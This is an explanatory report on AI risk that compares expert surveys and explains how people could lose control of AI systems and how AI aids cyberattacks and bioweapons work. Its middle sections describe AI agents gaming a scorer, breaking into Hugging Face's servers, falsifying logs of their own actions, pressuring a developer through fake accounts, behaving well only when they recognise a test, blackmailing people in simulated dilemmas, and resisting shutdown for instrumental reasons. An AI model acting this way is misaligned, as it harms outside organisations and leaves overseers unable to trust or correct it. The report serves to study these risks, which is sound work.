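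In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the survey's main coder, presents this result as a corrective to media hype and points out that existential risk did not make the top ten. That is true, but the ranking depends on how the coders divided the answers into 51 categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety are five separate categories. Together they come to as much as 12.0%, which is more than malicious use. The true total is probably somewhat lower, since some answers will have had two of these labels and a few may have had nothing to do with losing control.

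Merging categories also raises the total for concerns about how people use AI. O'Donovan and colleagues calculate that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so these concerns rank first under either method of counting. But merging turns worries about advanced AI itself from a scattering of small categories into a substantial minority of answers.

The leading categories are also vague. Karanam notes that few of the people who worried about misuse described a particular use, and that the term can become a catch-all. One typical answer was that AI is a powerful tool that could fall into the wrong hands. That could mean a student cheating in an exam or a state building weapons.

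Answers varied with what researchers expected of AI. In the sample, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the survey did not define AGI or include a question about when it would arrive. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group named hype more often (10%, compared with 2%). These results are consistent with the idea that people worry about human-level AI only if they expect it to arrive, but the survey cannot show which belief came first, and being gripped by the danger may lead someone to see the technology as inevitable.

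The worries that O'Donovan and colleagues collected from researchers mostly concern how people and companies use AI. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but this goes further than the evidence. Half of the same researchers thought AGI inevitable, and someone who expects radical change can still worry most about fraud this year.

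### How both rankings can be right

When researchers ask experts to name only one worry, a risk that every expert ranks second gets no mentions. Ratings record what experts think of every risk they assess, including those they would never name first.

A group of 100 researchers could all be certain that AI will make fraud worse and all think there is a 5% chance that AI will escape control and kill millions. If asked what worries them most, they might all write "fraud", because it is certain and already happening. If asked which risk is more likely to cause a catastrophe, they would all choose loss of control. A reporter could truthfully write either that no researcher named loss of control as the main worry or that every researcher saw a 5% chance of millions of deaths.

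When a survey asks about "worry", respondents must decide for themselves how much weight to give a risk's likelihood, its severity, how soon it might happen and their own power to do something about it. The Delphi rating fixes most of these choices by specifying a five-year period and describing each level of harm, so its results are clearer but cover a narrower question.

The five-year limit also affects the ranking. An expert who expects human-level AI in 2045 may think misalignment extremely dangerous and still rate it low for the period to 2030, while one who expects human-level AI in 2028 would count the full danger. Ratings of fraud and false information do not depend on the arrival date in this way. Some of the disagreement over misalignment may therefore be about timelines.

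Each study also contains evidence that the form of the question affects the answers. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of harms to choose from, the use of data without consent came in the top three. In the open answers, the figures were 4.0% for privacy and 1.1% for problems with training data. Few people seem to think of consent first, but many agree it is a problem when they see it on a list.

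In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. Disinformation and influence campaigns ranked third among the concerns, with 22.1%, but were not in the top five for severity. Some of the difference reflects who answered, because the whole panel chose top concerns while only self-declared specialists rated severity.

The panel of specialists was far from agreeing on a single greatest danger, even after reading one another's reasons. If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% of them would have chosen each risk. About twice that share chose weapons and cyberattacks, and slightly fewer, 23.5%, chose power centralisation.

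### How the answer changes with other groups

Twenty of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed placed automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but such counts are imprecise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the same study as finding that 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. The lower count is odd, because "serious" sounds like the easier standard to meet. The two figures probably come from different ways of categorizing the same interviews.

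People tend to name the dangers closest to their own work. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, and they disagreed about almost everything except how AI would be governed. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. In the University College London survey, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men. Company researchers were more likely than others to name hype, and hardly any of them mentioned the environment.

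The public shares many of the experts' worries about AI but is less enthusiastic about it. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Both groups' top three concerns were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was people spending less time with each other. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public, and 36% of the public saw no way AI could improve people's lives. The researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, so small differences between the groups are not meaningful.

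In 2025 the Pew Research Center made a similar comparison between the views of the US public and those of 1,013 people it counted as AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. The public was much more worried than the experts about losing work to AI. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, found Americans still concerned about jobs, hopeful about AI's contribution to science, and in favour of slowing AI down without stopping it.

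O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. We can therefore infer little about how dangerous experts think AI is from a finding that they are "positive about AI".

All of these rankings may be out of date. The University College London researchers answered in mid-2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot, and the Delphi panel finished in November 2025. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes dramatic changes over the following year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and use in AI research. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security specialists, closed before the recent incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili,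 was sure those incidents would have influenced the results.

Concern among researchers appears to have grown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. But they might want this because of concerns about jobs, bioweapons or loss of control, so the result doesn't show which risks they had in mind.

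### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some researchers see the attention given to human extinction as a problem in itself. They argue that ministers, journalists and funders have limited time, and that focusing on a disaster that may never happen leaves less of it for people whom AI is already harming. One member of the Delphi panel pointed out that biased systems already influence court risk assessments and organ transplant decisions, to the disadvantage of particular groups.

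O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that a few technology leaders and famous scientists dominate the debate, and that some of them have a financial stake in how people see the technology. They say talk of superintelligence makes AI sound like a matter for experts, which discourages the public from taking part in decisions about ordinary things such as training data or automated hiring. They want policymakers and researchers to work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

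One of the two claims in this case is that existential risk gets more coverage than its likelihood justifies. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI and security, took this view in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the Delphi study, told ABC News that he gave the scenario some credence, though he thought it very uncertain whether AI could improve itself in a runaway loop. Surveys of what people worry about cannot settle the claim, because the right amount of coverage depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. The 3.4% of researchers who named existential risk first were not estimating either.

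The other claim is that the coverage reduces concern about everything else. The University College London results are evidence against this, at least for researchers. A year after the open letters of 2023 had put extinction in the headlines, the great majority of them still named something else. Researchers may be unusually hard to distract because they know the technology, but the British public, surveyed in 2023, also put disinformation, data and cybercrime first.

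Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they saw.

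This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed amount of worry and one fear pushes out another. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliament has limited days for debate and a research funder has a fixed budget. Experiments with headlines cannot measure whether a government that sets up a team to test for bioweapons risk would otherwise have hired inspectors to check hiring software.

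Whether the two sets of concerns compete also depends on the remedy, and they compete little when one remedy addresses both. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can enable cyberattacks, produce disinformation and speed up weapons development, so safeguards built into the model could reduce several risks at once. Stronger protection against theft, for example, would help against criminals today and against more dangerous uses later.

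A government could adopt every safeguard against rogue AI and still leave power centralisation, unemployment and inequality untouched. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi team's own summary, suggests that such problems may call for competition policy and labour protections alongside technical fixes. The charge of distraction is most likely to be right about these risks, if it is right about any, and the Delphi panel expected them to remain serious after mitigation.

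Some harms that seemed to lie in the future have since occurred. In 2024, a researcher could reasonably have called it speculative that an AI system would break out of a test and attack another company. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attack is now a matter for investigators and courts.

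## How could people lose control of AI systems?

People could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending it, and without the system having anything like hatred or ambition. The usual account has five steps. First, developers reward what they can measure. Second, the system learns something slightly different from what they meant. Third, tests fail to reveal the difference. Fourth, people therefore give the system more freedom to act. Fifth, by the time the difference matters, it has become hard to correct. Researchers have seen at least mild forms of the first four steps in real systems, but the case for the fifth still rests mostly on argument.

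### From a flawed reward to a system nobody can correct

Suppose a developer trains a model to write software and rewards it whenever its program passes a set of automatic tests. One exercise asks for a program that calculates the sales tax on an order, and the tests are twenty sample orders. The model can earn the full reward by writing a program that applies the tax rules, or by writing one that just lists the correct answers for those twenty orders and fails on any other. Researchers call the second solution reward gaming, because the system scores well on the measure without achieving its purpose.

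The developer will probably catch anything this crude and add more tests. But training strengthens whatever earned the reward, so it doesn't favour honest work over gaming when both earn the same reward. "Write correct software", "make the tests pass" and "write what the reviewer will accept" are different goals, but they produce the same behaviour as long as the tests are good and the reviewer is careful, so a developer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell which goal the model has learned.

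Testing before release may not reveal the difference, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on the company's existing tests for misaligned behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study that put models in invented workplace dilemmas, similarly found that Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real.

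Neither result requires a plan to deceive anyone. A model trained on many test-like exercises could learn that such situations call for its best behaviour. Either way, the score no longer measures what the developer wants to know. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests.

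Good scores then encourage people to hand over more work. A firm that buys the programming model might check every line at first, then one change in ten, then only the changes that another model flags. Each reduction in checking saves money and looks reasonable given the record so far. But that record comes from situations where misbehaviour would have achieved little. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations where an AI system could go rogue and succeed. Nobody can safely test a powerful system in such a situation, so developers have to hope that good behaviour in safe situations carries over to dangerous ones.

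Correcting the model gets harder as the firm comes to depend on it. Only the model may be able to work with the software it wrote, and the programmers who could have replaced it may have left. Retraining can also remove a symptom without fixing its cause. The Anthropic study *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on cases resembling a particular test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. The researchers consider this risky because the developer loses the warning sign while most of the problem remains. A more capable system might also act to prevent its own correction.

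### Why very different goals could lead to the same behaviour

An AI system might resist correction even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it will usually achieve less of its goal, whatever that is, if someone switches it off or changes the goal. Money, computing power and access to other machines also help with most goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it "instrumental convergence" because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate steps.

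A simple counting argument suggests that most goals would give an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose that switching a system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it bring about any of nine others. If a goal is a ranking of these ten outcomes and every ranking is equally likely, the shutdown outcome comes first in one case out of ten, so nine goals out of ten give the system a reason to stay on. For a more capable system that could bring about 99 other outcomes, the figure is 99 out of 100, so on this argument the problem grows with ability.

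The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about AI for two decades, states the worry most starkly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the institute's position, argues that superintelligent AI would very probably pursue goals, that those goals would very probably be wrong, and that building it with anything like current methods would therefore be lethal.

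Even if nine in ten possible goals would cause trouble, the chance that a trained model has one of them may be lower, because training does not pick goals at random. Developers train models on many examples of helpful behaviour, and they can include examples of accepting correction and shutdown. If training works even moderately well, it will produce harmless goals more often than a random pick would.

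A trained model also might not pursue any goal consistently. It may instead have many habits, with different ones emerging in different situations. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence for this when they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a simulated dilemma and changed only the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved significantly more often under other names than under the name Claude, whereas a system with a fixed goal would have no reason to behave differently. The researchers suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI from science fiction.

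Supporters of the argument can reply that customers pay for consistency. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour is of little use, so developers train agents to persist for longer. For the argument to work, an agent only has to be consistent enough within one long task for extra access or resources to be worth acquiring. This reply seems right about resources but less convincing about shutdown, since a model can be very persistent at a task and still stop when told to.

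### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, the system resists correction. It might hide what it is doing, copy itself to machines its developer cannot reach, or disable whatever people would use to stop it. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions they can no longer check, until they can only guess whether to overrule the system.

People could lose control of an electricity grid in the second way. At first, an AI system runs the grid and engineers check its instructions against their own calculations. Ten years later, the grid has millions of batteries and cars trading power every second, nobody can do the calculations by hand, and the engineers who once did them have retired. The off switch still works, but using it would black out several cities. The operators have lost most of their control over the system, even if it has obeyed every instruction they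 gave it.

Security measures such as monitoring and isolation help against a system that resists correction, but they would not help the grid's operators, who would need trained people, a simpler method to fall back on, and limits on what they delegate. Passive loss of control also makes active loss easier, because a misaligned system has less to hide if nobody can check its work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

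The largest documented case of AI agents escaping their limits happened in July 2026, when OpenAI ran an evaluation of hacking skill called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was meant to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat to get a passing score. They found one another and ended up breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

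OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and one of them handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

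The agents could already produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have cheated without the attack. Like the program that lists twenty sample orders, the agents were gaming a measure, but they also harmed another company.

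Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained some false entries, all on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to the version of the investigation posted on LessWrong.

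The incident is strong evidence that current agents can gain access nobody gave them, coordinate in the hundreds and ignore limits they recognise, all in pursuit of an ordinary goal. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems would try to take power. The investigators found no shared motive among the agents to gain lasting freedom from OpenAI. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to avoid shutdown. But some joined the attack to obtain credentials and shared computing infrastructure, as the argument about resources would predict.

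To get a test score, 700 agents attacked a company unrelated to their tasks, so a catastrophe would not necessarily require a more ambitious goal. Much more capable agents with an equally narrow goal could do irreversible damage. This incident is not evidence of how likely that is, because these agents lacked that ability and did not cause harm on that scale.

The investigation also had limits. OpenAI defined its scope, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues say that any redaction important to their conclusions is marked in the report.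 Their account of motives comes largely from the written reasoning of the agents they investigated, which may be incomplete.

### Assurances that have gone out of date

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic reported that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A second search, of roughly 481 million, found no others as severe.

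During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have noticed they were being tested. Either explanation could also account for Sonnet 4.5's score of 0%.

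All of these models were being tested rather than working for customers, so the 2025 sentence may still be true if read narrowly. But it no longer supports the conclusion that reassured readers, that misaligned behaviour occurs only in simulations. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. That judgement also needs qualifying, because agents have since broken into real organisations and worked together for days without permission. None of these incidents shows a system keeping itself running for long against a determined effort to stop it.

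### Why METR judged the risk low

Anthropic's own estimate of the risk from misaligned models has risen slightly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's successor to that document, says the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings has risen from "very low" to "low".

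Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several arguments for the new rating. The company thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at acting unnoticed. It also thinks they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that every test has missed. If they did, it expects that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

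In October, METR reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

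The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Their reasoning matters more here than their verdict. A system that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever its goals, but this protection weakens as models become more capable, and it would be much weaker for human-level AI. The reviewed models date from July, and Anthropic has since built Mythos 5.2. As capabilities grow, safety has to depend more on safeguards and training, the parts of the case that METR trusted less.

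### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment training has to change how the model behaves in situations it has never seen. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether it does, using three simulated dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured each copy's average rate of misbehavior across the three dilemmas.

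| Extra training material | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, with a twenty-eighth as much text as the row above | About 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because what the model learned carried over to a different kind of situation. In the training material, the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma, while in the test the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act. This version of the model also did best overall in a separate, broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better can work better than showing it good actions alone. The quality of the reasoning also mattered a great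 deal, since misbehaviour went back up to 19% when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well, which cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. That is a large improvement, but a model that blackmails people in a fifth of such cases still can't be trusted to do important work unsupervised. Narrower training has limits too. Anthropic trained its released model Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

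Seven months later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) gave a less hopeful summary of Anthropic's experience. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that some methods generalize, in experiments on older models and simulated tests, while Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models from several companies still sabotaged code and assisted fraud in simulations.

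AI may help find better methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could work on these problems only because people already knew how to measure them. Anthropic adds that the audits are only proxies for real misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

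Developers are becoming less able to catch problems by reading a model's reasoning, because newer models can do more of it without writing it down.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that each of these incidents involved an ordinary human mistake. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, and a faulty setup connected Anthropic's models to the internet. In both companies' tests, the models had instructions to hack something. Engineers can correct mistakes like these, as they do with other software. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. The evidence on motives gives that criticism some support, since agents that attack a company to pass a test are not rebelling, though they are behaving very badly.

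The way AI systems behave in ordinary use also supports the sceptics. Even some of the people most worried about future AI regard present models as decent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". If the choice were between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would each reach after ideal reflection, Hubinger would find it close but would probably pick Claude's. Hubinger wrote this before the incidents of 2026, but those involved unusual tests and a tiny share of what AI systems do every day.

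A system would also have to succeed at many stages to take over. It would have to form a lasting goal that conflicts with people's goals, hide it, obtain computing power, and survive while its developer and other companies' AI systems searched for it. People could stop it at any stage, and failed attempts would give them warnings. If abilities improve gradually, the first serious attempts will come from systems too weak to succeed.

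Blaming human mistakes is the weaker part of this case. A sensible employee given an impossible task would report it, not break into another company. People will keep making mistakes, so a system that is safe only when nobody makes one is not safe enough for important work. Anthropic seems to have had second thoughts about this explanation. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wrote to Congress that misconfiguration explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later backed away from the letter.

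The argument about warnings is stronger and may be right. But it depends on developers noticing each attempt and fixing the cause, and training against a known failure can leave the cause in place. In July 2026, the agents mostly tried to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to deceive people. Agents trying to deceive their developers would give fewer warnings.

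## What harm could people do with AI on purpose?

People already use AI to commit fraud, blackmail victims and break into computers. The larger harms people fear, above all from biological weapons, are still predictions. AI could increase deliberate harm by lowering the skill an attacker needs, making each attempt cheaper, and letting experts do things they could not before. The evidence is strongest for cheaper attempts, and most of it comes from hacking.

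### Skill, cost and expertise

AI could increase the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks by lowering the skill needed. Suppose a company fires someone who cannot program, and that person wants revenge. Until recently, they would have had to learn hacking or hire a hacker. If an AI agent can find a way into the company's systems by itself, they may need only a subscription to it.

Cheaper break-in attempts increase the number of targets worth attacking. If a criminal pays a skilled hacker $5,000 per attempt and one attempt in 100 succeeds, each success costs $500,000, so only rich targets are worth attacking. If an AI agent makes the same attempt for $150, each success costs $15,000, and a business as small as a dental practice becomes worth attacking.

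A state's hacking unit already has skill and money, so AI matters to it mainly if the AI can find weaknesses that the unit's people miss or let a small team run many operations at once. Either change would affect how bad the worst attacks could be.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. An experiment that gives AI to only some novices tests the claim about skill. A test of a model working alone measures how much an attempt costs and how strong a defense the model can beat. Neither measures how much AI adds to an expert's abilities, and that claim has the least direct evidence.

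### Breaking into a hardened network

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took over the network without human help. Earlier test networks contained a weakness for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. It spent five months building the network, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

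The models started with a connection to the network but no password. AISI told them to gain administrator control of the fictional company's research systems and gave them no other guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

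The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks. The result is therefore evidence of how difficult an attack AI can carry out, as well as how much it costs. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

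Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same performance from them. It had also disabled one of Windows' stronger protections, which worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. A setup error let the models impersonate machines inside the network, so they did not have to break into its outer machines first.

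The most important difference is probably that no security team, human or AI, was defending the network. Automated software protected individual machines, but nobody responded to alerts, so an attacker didn't need to avoid setting them off. The NCSC has found that real attacks by AI agents are easy to detect, so a company with an attentive security team might have stopped some of these runs. Many organisations have no such team, though. Zorz also notes that Zero Energy had no real users to trick and no accumulated old systems. In those respects it was probably harder to break into than an ordinary company.

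### How quickly hacking ability has grown

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was beating Zero Energy, a much better defended network, every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

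AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied growth from nearly threefold a year to nearly sixfold. AISI calls such measures inexact because AI's abilities are so uneven.

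In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite", so on this evidence a model working alone still can't carry out the most difficult attacks. OpenAI nevertheless rates both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking ability under its own safety rules, and AISI said its results support that rating.

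### Attacks outside the laboratory

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that hackers had attacked organisations in several sectors with software that directs AI agents through a break-in. Security professionals originally wrote such software to test their own defences. One of these tools was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

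The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Documented attacks therefore mostly support the claim about cost. They are weaker evidence that AI has enabled people to carry out attacks they could not have managed before, because the NCSC did not report who was using the tools or what those people could have done without AI.

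Three weeks earlier, officials had said they could not yet see exploitation rising in step with the many software flaws AI was helping to uncover (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true if attackers are using AI to exploit old weaknesses and have not yet made much use of the new flaws. The NCSC expects worse, and in *Cyber chief* it predicts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

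### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of these annual losses under two scenarios, collected from its panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. In one, AI progresses slowly to 2030 and remains a capable assistant. In the other, it comes to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

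| Median expert forecast of losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The experts expect cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Even with slow progress, they expect losses to more than double from the 2025 level.

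These forecasts imply slower growth in losses than in recent years. Losses doubled between 2022 and 2025. If they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031, more than the median forecast for rapid progress. The experts may expect better defences, or they may have given too little weight to the trend. They did give a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more if progress is rapid.

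The FBI's total covers only what victims report, and it includes crimes that didn't involve AI. The $24 billion gap between the two scenarios is a better guide to what faster AI progress might add, although both scenarios are hypothetical.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack could kill far more people than almost any computer break-in, but it is harder to tell how much AI would help. A hacking agent can carry out a whole attack itself, while a chatbot that gives advice on biology still depends on someone with materials, equipment and manual skill. According to Inside Privacy's summary, Bengio and colleagues concluded in early 2026 that AI can produce laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting, but that how much this raises the real risk remains very uncertain.

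*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best experiment on the question, a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

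Only 5.2% of the group with AI (four people) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with the internet alone (five people). A difference of one person is too small to show an effect. AI users did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task before they failed.

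Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos can show good technique. As the weeks passed, those with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

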